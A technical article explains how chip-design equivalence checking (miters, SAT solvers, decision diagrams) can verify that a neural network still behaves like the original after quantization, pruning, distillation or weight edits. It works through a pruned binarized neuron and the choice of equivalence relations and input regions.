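# Hardware equivalence checking for comparing neural networks before and after an edit

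## How chip designers prove two circuits equal, and what a network edit is

Equivalence checking is a technique from chip design for proving that two versions of a digital circuit compute the same function. Designers rewrite a circuit many times to make it smaller, faster or less power-hungry, and after each rewrite they want to know that it still computes the same function. Engineers who work with neural networks have a similar problem. After training and testing a network, they may store its weights with fewer bits, cut parts out of it, or train a smaller network to copy it before putting it to use. If the original network raised an alarm whenever a pedestrian stepped into the road, someone has to establish that the altered one still does. Chip designers can often prove that two circuits are equivalent, but it is harder to say how much of their method carries over to neural networks.

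### Circuits and the miter

A combinational circuit has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs. All inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, and logic gates, wired without loops, compute the outputs from the inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an exclusive-or (XOR) gate when its two inputs differ. A NOT gate reverses its single input. Circuits with memory are harder to compare because their outputs also depend on earlier inputs. A neural network that turns one input into one output in a single pass has no memory either, so combinational circuits are the relevant starting point.

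A circuit that computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c) needs three gates. The circuit a AND (b OR c) needs only two and gives the same output on all eight possible inputs. Design software optimizes circuits by making many such replacements, most of them far less obvious.

*Hardware Equivalence and Property Verification* (Jiang and Villa, 2009) explains why designers check the result even when every replacement follows a valid rule. The transformations are correct in theory, but relying on that would require verifying the software that performs them, and so on without end. It is more practical to compare the circuit that went into each phase with the circuit that came out. This comparison is separate from property checking, which tests whether the design was what the designer wanted. If the earlier version contains a fault, an equivalent later version contains the same fault.

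Running both circuits on sample inputs can reveal a difference but can rarely prove that there is none. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs and therefore 2⁶⁴ input combinations. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years.

The standard way around this is to build a third circuit, called a miter. It feeds the same inputs to both versions, joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, and joins all the XOR gates with one OR gate. The output of that OR gate is 1 exactly when the two versions disagree on at least one output. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the de facto method in current practice, where the reference version is called the "golden" design and the other is called the implementation. To compare the circuits, an engineer can search for an input that makes the miter's output 1. If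 the search finds one, the circuits differ, and if a proof shows that no such input exists, they are equal.

### Clauses, solvers and decision diagrams

The programs that carry out the search do not usually read circuits. They read clauses. A clause is a list of variables, some of them negated, joined by OR, and the whole formula requires every clause to be true at once. Multiplying a circuit out into this form directly can make it explode. Take n AND gates with two inputs each, all feeding one OR gate: the direct conversion has 2ⁿ clauses, which is more than a million when n is 20. Tseitin (1968), in *On the Complexity of Derivation in Propositional Calculus*, avoided the growth by giving every subformula a variable of its own. Applied to a circuit, this means one new variable for each gate's output, plus a few clauses that force the variable to behave as the gate does. For an AND gate with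 inputs a and b and output c, three clauses are enough:

(¬c ∨ a) ∧ (¬c ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)

The first two clauses forbid c from being 1 while an input is 0, and the last forbids c from being 0 while both inputs are 1. An XOR gate takes four clauses. The circuit with 20 AND gates now needs 82 clauses: three for each AND gate, 21 for the OR gate, and one more requiring the final output to be 1. As long as no gate has very many inputs, the translation grows only in proportion to the number of gates. It adds variables, but any assignment that satisfies all the clauses still contains an input on which the circuit outputs 1.

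A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes such a list of clauses and looks for values that make all of them true. *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2006) describes how to read its answer for a miter. The designer adds a clause requiring the miter's output to be 1 and runs the solver. If the answer is "satisfiable", the solver also returns an assignment, which contains input values on which the two circuits disagree. The designer can use this counterexample for debugging. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", no such input exists, so the circuits are equal. The solver searches by fixing a variable and working out what the clauses then force, rather than by trying inputs one after another. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and records a new clause that excludes the same dead end in future.

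Sometimes a solver can't determine whether two circuits are equal. The problem is coNP-complete, which means it is hard in theory, and a solver may hit its time limit. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes circuit equivalence among its test problems, and some of its specialized solvers return "unknown" when a circuit does not have a layout they support. An "unknown" is not evidence that the circuits are equal. Chip designers make this result rarer with SAT sweeping, which proves internal signals of the two circuits equal and merges them before comparing the outputs.

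The other classic tool is the binary decision diagram, or BDD. It starts from a decision tree that tests the variables in order, branching left if a variable is 0 and right if it is 1, with the function's value at the end of each path. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) gives three rules for shrinking such a tree. The first merges all end points that have the same value, the second merges tests that have the same variable and the same two successors, and the third deletes any test whose two branches lead to the same place. In the paper's example, these rules reduce the tree for a function of three variables from 15 nodes to a diagram of five.

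Bryant proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) that once the order of the variables is fixed, every Boolean function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. The proof is by induction on the number of variables the function depends on. Setting the first of these variables to 0 or to 1 gives two smaller functions. Each has only one diagram by assumption, so there is only one way to put a test of the first variable on top of them. Two equal circuits therefore have the same diagram however their gates are arranged, and a program can compare the circuits by comparing their diagrams. In practice it builds the diagrams gate by gate, without writing out the truth table. BDDs were the prevalent tool until about 2000, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*. SAT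 solvers then took over because the diagrams of large arithmetic circuits outgrew the available memory.

### Four ways to edit a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights (numbers learned in training), adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The original network is the trained network used as the reference. The edited network is a version made from it, usually in one of four ways.

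Quantization means storing a network's weights, and sometimes the values passed between layers, with fewer bits. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, commonly uses 16 bits per weight. To run it on a phone or laptop, engineers may round the weights to 8, 4 or even 2 bits. A common scheme rounds the weights in small blocks, for example of 32 weights, and stores a scaling factor for each block. Quantization leaves the connections between neurons unchanged but slightly alters nearly every weight.

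Pruning removes parts of a network by setting individual weights to zero, deleting whole rows and columns from the tables of weights, or dropping entire layers. The remaining weights can keep their old values, but engineers often retrain the network afterwards to recover some of the lost accuracy.

Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to imitate the original's outputs. The two networks may have different numbers of layers and share no weights, so nothing inside one need correspond to anything inside the other.

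A direct weight edit changes chosen weights to change a chosen behavior, for example to replace an outdated fact that a language model repeats. The edit is meant to change the outputs on some inputs and leave the outputs on all others the same.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Two networks can both score 70% on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, while getting different questions right. The usual test of an edited network misses this because it compares only the network's overall accuracy with the original's. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after an edit "flips". They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2%, while up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. As they pruned more of the network, flips rose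 steadily while accuracy barely changed.

The flips cancel surprisingly well, given that a four-choice question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between the model's best and second-best options. A small disturbance can swap the two when the margin is thin, and margins are thinner on questions the model was already getting wrong. When they quantized the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct answers on one benchmark changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. There are fewer wrong answers, but they change more often, and a fair share of those changes are to the right option.

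Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) report a more recent case in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. They quantized the language model Teuken-7B to 4 bits and tested it on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Accuracy went from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of the answers (about 89 of 1,838) flipped, split almost evenly between wrong answers that became right and right answers that became wrong. The model's next-word probabilities changed much more: on average, 56% of the total probability would have to be reassigned to recover the original distribution. They also cite work by Xu and colleagues in which quantization destroyed a model's safety training but left its accuracy effectively unchanged.

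Counting flips is clearly better than comparing averages, but it covers only the questions in the benchmark, and a network in use will receive other inputs. An equivalence proof covers every input in the set it is stated for.

### One neuron before and after pruning

A single neuron can illustrate the whole procedure. It belongs to a binarized neural network (BNN), which translates directly into logic gates because its weights and activations take only two values. The original neuron has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and fires (outputs 1) when at least two of them are 1. An engineer prunes the connection to x₃ and leaves the threshold at two. The edited neuron fires only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, which makes it an AND gate. The miter compares the two neurons on each of the eight possible inputs.

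| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Original neuron | Edited neuron | Miter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The miter outputs 1 on two rows, (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). These are the inputs on which x₃ determined the original neuron's output. A SAT solver run on this miter would return "satisfiable" and one of the two rows. The decision diagrams also differ. With the variables tested in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, the original neuron's diagram has four tests and the edited neuron's has two, one of x₁ and one of x₂.

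A test set could easily miss both differences, because the two neurons agree on the other six rows. The direction of the error matters too. If firing means "warn the driver", the edited neuron gives no extra warnings, but it misses two that the original would have given. Lowering the threshold to one after the pruning would restore those two warnings but would also add false ones on (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). No threshold makes the neurons equal, because the original depends on x₃ and the edited neuron cannot.

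Chip designers intend an optimization to preserve the function exactly, so a miter that can output 1 means that a person or a program made a mistake. Zhu and colleagues made the unequal pairs of circuits for their experiments by altering a few nodes at random. Most network edits are not meant to preserve the function exactly. Some do, such as deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, but rounding millions of weights will almost always change some output, and the engineer who does it knows this beforehand. Dutta and colleagues describe the aim of compression as a model that mimics the original "as closely as possible", which is a weaker requirement than identity, and a direct weight edit that changed no outputs would have failed. Requiring identical outputs on every input would therefore reject nearly every edit, harmless or dangerous, so engineers have to decide which differences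 count before they build a miter for two networks.

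## Stating what must stay the same

A claim that two networks are equivalent specifies an input region, which is the set of inputs the claim covers, and a relation that must hold between the two outputs for every input in that region. Engineers have to choose both before they run a solver, because the solver searches only for violations of what they specified. If they choose the wrong relation, the solver can still return a valid proof and will not reveal the mistake. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) build one formula for each network and a third that is true when the outputs violate the relation. If no input makes all three true, the networks are equivalent in the chosen sense.

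### Five relations

Let f be the original network, g the edited network and X the input region. Each network returns a list of numbers, and fᵢ(x) is the i-th number f returns on input x. In a classifier, these numbers are scores, one per class, and the answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which engineers read as the network's confidence in each class.

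| Relation | What must hold for every x in X | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equivalence | f(x) = g(x) | New implementation of the same network |
| ε-equivalence | fᵢ(x) and gᵢ(x) differ by less than ε, for every i | Controller |
| Top-1 equivalence | f and g give the highest score to the same class | Classifier |
| δ-top-1 equivalence | If f has confidence of at least δ in a class, f and g both give that class the highest score | Classifier with a confidence threshold |
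| One-sided preservation | If f(x) is in a set W of outputs, so is g(x) | Safety filter |

Strict equivalence is the right claim when engineers mean to change only how a computer carries out the calculation. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) calls this *implementation equivalence* and presents a tool that compares two versions of a model's computation by applying rewrite rules to them. Quantization and pruning usually need a weaker claim.

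For a controller, such as a network that sets a steering angle, the size of the error matters, and ε should be based on the error the vehicle can tolerate. For a classifier, a small ε does not guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose the original network returns (0.51, 0.49) and the edited network returns (0.49, 0.51). Each score has changed by only 0.02, so the networks are ε-equivalent on this input for ε = 0.03, but the label is different. Outputs can also differ widely without changing the label, as with (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01), where each score differs by 0.48. An ε-bound does guarantee the same label wherever the original's top score exceeds every other score by at least 2ε, because each score changes by less than ε and the gap therefore shrinks by less than 2ε.

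Top-1 equivalence is often too strict for a large region, because the original network's top two classes are nearly tied somewhere in it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proposed δ-top-1 equivalence for this reason, and also because directly bounding the difference between two networks does not help verify top-1 equivalence. However, δ-top-1 equivalence covers only inputs that the original classifies with high confidence. If δ is 0.9 and the original classifies an input as "pedestrian" with confidence 0.6, the edited network may classify it as "shadow" without violating the property.

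A solver can handle the confidence threshold as a gap between scores. If one class has confidence of at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ. Under softmax, the ratio of two confidences is e raised to the difference between their scores, so the top score must lead every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. With more than two classes, the gap condition also admits some inputs below the threshold. With ten classes, for example, a lead of 2.2 over each of the other nine gives a confidence of only 0.5. A proof remains valid because it covers every input the definition includes, but the solver may report a disagreement on an input that the definition excludes.

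One-sided preservation suits a safety filter, where W is the set of outputs that block a request. The edited filter must block every request the original blocks and may block others. A filter that blocks everything would meet this requirement, so engineers also need a limit on false alarms. They can measure false alarms on ordinary requests or state the limit as a second claim.

Engineers often prune a network and then quantize the result, so it matters whether the proofs for two edits combine into one. Strict equivalence, top-1 equivalence and one-sided preservation all carry through a chain of edits if every step uses the same region. ε-equivalence does not, because the changes can add up. With ε = 0.1, an output can go from 0.50 to 0.58 and then to 0.66, so each change is within the limit but the total change of 0.16 exceeds it. δ-top-1 equivalence does not carry through either, because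 the first edit may keep the class but lower the confidence below δ, and the second proof then no longer covers that input.

### The pruned neuron again

The pruned neuron from the previous section fires only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Whether it is strictly equivalent to the original depends on the region of inputs the claim covers. If the region contains all eight inputs, strict equivalence fails, because the miter outputs 1 on two of them. If it contains only inputs with x₃ = 0, strict equivalence holds, because the original then also fires only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1.

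The property "if the edited neuron fires, the original fires" also holds over all eight inputs, because the edited neuron fires only on (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and the original fires on both. The reverse, "if the original fires, the edited neuron fires", fails on the same two inputs as strict equivalence. To check only one direction, an engineer replaces the miter's XOR gate with a gate that outputs 1 when the neuron in the "if" clause fires and the other does not.

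If the neuron's firing warns the driver, safety requires the edited neuron to fire whenever the original does, and that implication fails. If firing unlocks a door instead, safety requires the edited neuron to fire only when the original does. That implication holds, so the edited neuron never unlocks a door that the original would have kept locked.

### Equivalence and safety properties

Engineers can also prove a safety property of the edited network alone, for example that the brake command is at least 0.8 whenever an obstacle is within ten meters. This differs from proving equivalence, because the edited network can satisfy the property while disagreeing with the original everywhere else, and two equivalent networks can both violate it. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives other examples, such as a network sorting its inputs or its decision depending only on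 a chosen subset of the input features.

If only the property matters, proving it again on the edited network is more direct, and some methods reuse parts of the original network's proof. Proving equivalence is useful when people trust the original network for reasons that nobody has managed to write down as a list of properties.

A proof of equivalence can also show that a known property of the original network holds for the edited one, provided the equivalence relation preserves what the property is about. Strict equivalence preserves any property of inputs and outputs within the region. Top-1 equivalence preserves the claim that a decision depends only on certain features, since that claim concerns only the winning class. It does not preserve the braking rule, which concerns a number. ε-equivalence preserves the braking rule if the original network satisfies it by a large enough margin.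 For example, if the original always brakes with at least 0.85 and ε is 0.05, the edited network always brakes with more than 0.8.

### Precedents in circuits and programs

Chip designers have long dealt with cases where two circuits need to match on only some inputs. For example, a circuit that drives a one-digit display receives the digit as four bits. Four bits have 16 patterns, but only ten stand for digits. Designers call the other six don't-care conditions because the optimized circuit may output anything on them. To make the miter ignore these patterns, designers add a small circuit that outputs 1 only on the ten valid ones, and combine its output with the miter's through an AND gate. The neuron with x₃ fixed at 0 is the same kind of case, so the proof applies in use only while x₃ stays at 0.

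Software engineers call a similar idea conditional equivalence, which means that two programs return the same result on all inputs that satisfy a stated precondition. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, illustrate it with a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. An optimized version takes a second argument, s, as a running total. The two versions agree when s starts at 0. For any other s, the second result exceeds the first by s. This is an example of what they call relational equivalence, where the results differ in a precisely specified way. A solver found that relation automatically in about three seconds.

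Both notions belong to regression verification, which Strichman and Godlin proposed in *Regression Verification* as a counterpart to regression testing. Regression testing checks that a new version of a program produces the same outputs as the old one on a set of tests. They proposed regression verification because programmers rarely write formal specifications beyond simple assertions, whereas the old version is already available for comparison. When verification finds a difference, the user decides whether it is a bug or a legitimate change. A single change can produce exponentially many counterexamples, so Strichman and Godlin planned to let users describe the permitted changes in advance. They left open the question of which variables to compare so that a property proved for an early version still holds in later ones.

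A direct weight edit to a language model needs this kind of description. If the edit replaces an outdated fact, the equivalence claim should exclude questions about that fact, and a separate property should require the edited model to answer them with the new fact. Separating those questions from all others is much harder than listing six unused bit patterns.

### Choosing the input region

The largest possible region is the whole input domain. Checking all of it makes sense for a circuit, or for a small network with binary inputs, where any combination might occur. It makes less sense for images, because nearly all of the 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 28-by-28 grayscale images with 256 shades look like noise. An edited classifier that disagrees with the original only on noise may be acceptable, but it would fail the check.

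A box gives each input a lower and an upper bound, which Eleftheriadis and colleagues add to the formula as inequalities. Boxes work well for sensor readings with known limits, but they don't capture relationships between inputs, so a box for a car might include a high speed with all four wheels locked. If a counterexample there is of no practical interest, the engineer has to add a constraint and run the check again.

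The third common choice is a small ball around each of a set of test points. The ball usually contains every input whose values each lie within some radius of the test point's corresponding values, so each pixel of an image may become slightly lighter or darker. This choice is attractive largely because solvers work best on small regions. Teuber and colleagues object that earlier work on equivalence gave guarantees only for such small parts of the input space, and that balls around data points need not be meaningful.

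*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives good evidence for the objection. It shows that in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a new image can lie much farther from the nearest training image than an adversarial example does. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. A ball in which the network is always right has to stop short of the adversarial example, so it cannot reach the new image. Such balls around the training images covered 0% of the test images. A ball for an equivalence claim can extend past an adversarial example if both networks give the same wrong answer, and has to stop only where they disagree. But a proof for small balls will still leave out most of the inputs that the network receives in use.

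Geng and colleagues instead propose regions based on activation patterns. They record which neurons are nearly always on, or nearly always off, for training images of a given digit, and take all inputs that produce the same pattern. The patterns they could verify covered up to 84% of the test images. Including more neurons in a pattern can exclude more images of other digits, but also more images of the intended digit. For the digit 0, a pattern made only of neurons that behaved identically on every training image matched 967 of 980 test zeros and 20 images of other digits. Adding neurons that were consistent on 99% of the training images reduced the matches to 775 zeros and one image of another digit. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible, since each neuron left out can enlarge the region.

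These studies verify single networks, but an activation pattern in the original network also defines a set of inputs on which to compare the original and edited networks. The miter already contains the original's neurons, so the solver needs no separate model to check whether an input produces the pattern. The edited network does not need matching neurons.

### Formal local implication

In *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025) make a one-sided claim about two networks within small balls of inputs. One network implies another on a region if the second correctly classifies every input there that the first does. For an engineer replacing a network, the useful claim is that the original implies the edited one.

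Their method compares decision margins. A margin is the correct class's score minus another class's score, so it is positive when the correct class is ahead. The method subtracts the original network's margin from the edited network's and looks for the smallest difference anywhere in the ball. If that minimum is at least zero for every wrong class, the edited network's margins are never below the original's, so it is right wherever in the ball the original is. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so they solve an easier problem in which linear inequalities enclose each neuron's activation function. The resulting estimate can be too low but never too high, so an estimate of at least zero proves that the true minimum is also at least zero.

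Bounding both networks together on the same input can greatly narrow the range of possible differences between them. Bounding each network separately can pair the original's best input with the edited network's worst one, although these are different inputs. For quantized MNIST networks and balls of radius 0.001, the joint calculation narrowed the range by 98.7%. For distilled networks, whose weights no longer resemble the original's, it narrowed the range by 32.8%.

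Baninajjar and colleagues tested pruned, quantized and distilled networks on four datasets: MNIST, the small color photographs of CIFAR10, brain recordings from people with epilepsy (CHB-MIT) and heart recordings from people with arrhythmia (MIT-BIH). For MNIST and CIFAR10 they used the first 100 test images, and comparisons averaged about 7 to 44 seconds on a laptop. On MNIST, they could prove that a quantized network implied the original more often than they could prove the reverse, which is more useful. Pruned and quantized networks showed the same pattern on both medical datasets. Distilled networks did better on CIFAR10 and the heart recordings, where the original implied the distilled network more often than the reverse. On the medical data, the number of proofs fell as the balls grew.

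The method requires that the margin does not shrink, which is stronger than implication, so a low percentage does not mean that the edited network fails where the original succeeds. If the margin falls from 5 to 4, both networks are still right, but the proof fails. Baninajjar and colleagues compared an ordinary network and two trained to resist adversarial examples. At radius 0.001, a standard verifier proved all three correct throughout the ball for 100% of the samples. Each network must therefore imply the others on every sample, yet the margin method proved between 0% and 57% of the implications, depending on the pair. The percentages do show that the margins differ, and the verifier's results also differed between the networks at radius 0.04, where it could prove only 17%, 29% and 87% of the samples. Baninajjar and colleagues note that their method can test plain implication instead,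 by requiring the original's margin to be positive and minimizing only the edited network's.

### From "refuses dangerous requests" to a formula

For images and sensor readings, engineers can at least specify a region of inputs mathematically. A requirement such as "refuses dangerous requests" has no obvious formal equivalent, so someone has to define which requests are dangerous and which outputs count as refusals.

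Verification tools work most easily with regions of numbers, so one approach is to turn each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and draw a region around it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how well this works for two small classifiers, one that recognized questions like "Are you a robot?" and one that recognized medical queries. When they drew tiny cubes around the training sentences, the tool verified 88.67% of the cubes for the first classifier and 97.86% for the second. But the cubes contained only 1.95% and 0.09% of a large set of automatically generated variants, with misspellings, missing words and similar changes. One large box around the relevant sentences contained 50.91% and 37.13% of the variants, but the tool could not verify it for either classifier.

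Casadio and colleagues improved the balance by fitting a box around each sentence and its variants. For medical queries, the boxes contained 28.74% of the variants, and a stronger verifier proved 61.57% of the boxes. Even a good box can contain sentences with a different meaning. When they asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, it produced one about whether someone enjoys conversation. If the embedding places both questions in the same box, the proof guarantees that the network will answer the second one wrongly.

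Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied a similar idea to guardrail classifiers, which screen the requests sent to a language model. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier, took the vectors from its last layer before the final decision, and drew boxes around them. The boxes represented harmful prompts, and the output condition required every point in them to score above a threshold. The final step is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so the score is lowest at the corner with the lower bound of each coordinate that has a positive weight and the upper bound of each that has a negative weight. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

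Every box configuration failed for the classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the failures were real, since several toxic prompts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. But the method checks only the final step of the classifier, covers only the kind of harm in its sample, and cannot turn a failing point back into text. The box for the Llama classifier also contained only 23% of the toxic prompts that Kezins and colleagues held back for testing.

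These boxes cause a further problem for comparing two networks. If an edit changes the earlier layers, the same prompt produces different vectors in the two classifiers, so a point in the original's last layer is not a shared input. The comparison has to start from the prompt and include every layer, which requires the heavy computation that Kezins and colleagues avoided.

One-sided preservation removes some of the difficulty, because the original filter can serve as the definition of "dangerous". The claim is that the edited filter blocks every request the original blocks. Nobody has to describe harmful requests in advance, but the edited filter may miss any request that the original missed. The output condition is easy to state for a filter with a score and a threshold, but much harder for a chatbot, which refuses in text. An engineer could count an answer as a refusal if it opens with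 one of a list of fixed phrases, but a model can open with an apology and then give the dangerous instructions.

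## Turning two networks into one Boolean circuit

After choosing a relation and an input region, engineers must express both networks as logic gates. This is easiest for binarized neural networks. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first exact translation of a deep network into a Boolean formula. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) independently gave another, which uses chip design software. Networks with 8-bit integers need similar steps but much larger circuits.

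### A binarized neuron as a count

In a BNN, each weight and activation is either +1 or −1. The product of an input and its weight is therefore +1 when the two are equal and −1 when they differ. If the circuit represents +1 by 1 and −1 by 0, an XNOR gate can do the multiplication, because it outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs are equal. The weights are constants after training, so each XNOR gate simplifies to a wire if the weight is +1 or a NOT gate if it is −1.

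Adding up the products then amounts to counting the +1s. If p of the n products are +1, the other n − p are −1, so the sum is 2p − n. Cheng and colleagues give an example with five inputs, one of them a constant that acts as the neuron's bias. Three products are +1 and two are −1, so the sum is 1. Their neurons fire when the sum is at least 0, so this one needs at least three +1 products to fire.

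Most BNNs also rescale the sum before comparing it with 0. This step, called batch normalization, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned factor α and adds a learned offset γ. If s is the weighted sum and b the bias, the neuron fires when

α(s + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0

Everything here except s is a constant. If α is positive, the condition is the same as s ≥ C, where C = μ − b − σγ/α, or equivalently p ≥ (C + n)/2, since s = 2p − n. The count p is a whole number, so the encoder can round (C + n)/2 up to an integer threshold, D, which replaces all the real-valued constants without changing when the neuron fires.

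Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, work through an example neuron with three inputs, each of weight +1, and the constants b = −2, μ = −0.37, σ = 1, α = 0.8 and γ = 2. These give C = −0.87 and (C + 3)/2 = 1.065, which rounds up to 2. So the neuron fires when at least two of its inputs are 1, as does the original neuron in the running example.

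If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the neuron fires when the count is low enough. Kovásznai, Gajdár and Narodytska (2021), in *Portfolio solver for verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, reverse the inequality in this case, but the formula printed in the 2018 paper does not. A program that used the 2018 formula as printed would encode a different network, and a proof about that network would not apply to the real one.

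### Writing the count as clauses

The condition "at least D of these n signals are 1" still has to become clauses. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter, which introduces a variable r(i, j) that is 1 exactly when at least j of the first i signals are 1. If lᵢ is the i-th signal, the main rule is

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) OR (lᵢ AND r(i − 1, j − 1))

At least j of the first i signals are 1 if at least j of the first i − 1 are 1, or if at least j − 1 of those are 1 and signal i is also 1. The last variable, r(n, D), is the neuron's output.

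The sequential counter needs about n × D variables. A neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and a threshold of 392 would need about 307,000. Counting in binary takes a far smaller circuit, with roughly one full adder per input. A full adder is a circuit of five gates that adds three bits and returns a two-bit total. The advantage of the sequential counter is that its clauses let the solver fix the neuron's output as soon as D signals are 1, or so many are 0 that the count cannot reach D.

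Baluta and colleagues instead use a circuit that sorts the signals so that the 1s come first, then read the signal in position D. Cheng and colleagues also tried sorting, but found no benefit. With any of these encodings, the formulas can easily reach millions of variables and clauses for a few hundred neurons, according to Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. For this reason, some later solvers accept the counting condition directly.

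### The winning class and the joint formula

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, and the circuit can again compare two scores by counting. Where two classes have the same weight for an input, that input adds the same amount to both scores, so the comparison can ignore it. In an example from Narodytska and colleagues, the scores are x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and −x₁ + x₂ + 0.2, with x₁ and x₂ each +1 or −1. The first score is higher only when x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, so the comparison reduces to an AND gate with one inverted input. With ten classes, the circuit compares each class with the other nine, and a class wins if no other class scores higher.

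In the encoding by Kovásznai and colleagues, two classes that tie for the highest score both count as winners. If the original network has a single winner and the edited one has a tie, the outputs count as different, even if the software would break the tie in favor of the same class. A proof of equivalence is still valid, but the solver may report a difference that never occurs in use.

To compare two networks, Narodytska and colleagues give both the same input variables and require their labels, o₁ and o₂, to differ:

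(x is in the region) ∧ BNN₁(x, o₁) ∧ BNN₂(x, o₂) ∧ (o₁ ≠ o₂)

If this formula is unsatisfiable, the networks are top-1 equivalent on the region, which in their version is a box.

Both networks must receive the same input. Many BNNs begin by turning each pixel's gray value into a bit with a learned cut-off. Kovásznai and colleagues assume that both networks use the same cut-offs, so their comparison can start from the bits. If an edit changes the cut-offs, the comparison has to start from the gray values.

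For δ-top-1 equivalence, the engineer adds a circuit that checks whether the original network's top score has the required lead. An AND gate then combines this circuit's output with the miter's, the same way as for don't-care conditions.

### The pruned neuron in full

The original neuron in the running example has three signals and a threshold of two, and its sequential counter simplifies to four gates: u, v, w and f. The edited neuron, g, is a single AND gate, and m is the miter's output.

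| Variable | Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| u | x₁ OR x₂ | (u ∨ ¬x₁), (u ∨ ¬x₂), (¬u ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂) |
| v | x₁ AND x₂ | (¬v ∨ x₁), (¬v ∨ x₂), (v ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) |
| w | x₃ AND u | (¬w ∨ x₃), (¬w ∨ u), (w ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬u) |
| f | v OR w | (f ∨ ¬v), (f ∨ ¬w), (¬f ∨ v ∨ w) |
| g | x₁ AND x₂ | (¬g ∨ x₁), (¬g ∨ x₂), (g ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) |
| m | f XOR g | (¬m ∨ f ∨ g), (¬m ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g), (m ∨ ¬f ∨ g), (m ∨ f ∨ ¬g) |

A final clause, (m), requires the miter to output 1, which makes 20 clauses over nine variables. The solutions can easily be found by hand. Since m is 1, f and g must differ. If g were 1, then x₁ and x₂ would both be 1, which would make v and f 1 as well, a contradiction. So g is 0 and f is 1. The gate v has the same inputs as g, so it is also 0, and w must be 1. That requires x₃ = 1 and exactly one of x₁ and x₂ to be 1, which gives (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), the two inputs in the earlier truth table. Adding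 the clause (¬x₃) restricts the region to x₃ = 0, where the neurons agree, so the formula has no solution.

A difference in one neuron does not always change the network's output. Baluta and colleagues describe a network whose output is 1 only when all five of its hidden neurons fire. The first fires when at least two of the three inputs are 1. Each of the others fires on every input except one, which is (0,1,0) for the second neuron, (1,0,0) for the third, (0,0,1) for the fourth and (1,1,0) for the fifth.

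In one edited version, an attacker has removed all nine connections into the second, third and fourth neurons, so that they always fire. The network is still strictly equivalent to the original, because the first neuron is already off on the three inputs this affects. In another version, the attacker has removed only the connection from x₂ to the first neuron. This changes that neuron's behavior on (0,1,1) and (1,1,0), but the network's output changes only on (0,1,1), because the fifth neuron keeps the output at 0 on (1,1,0) either way. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a miter will find a difference.

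### Building miters with chip design tools

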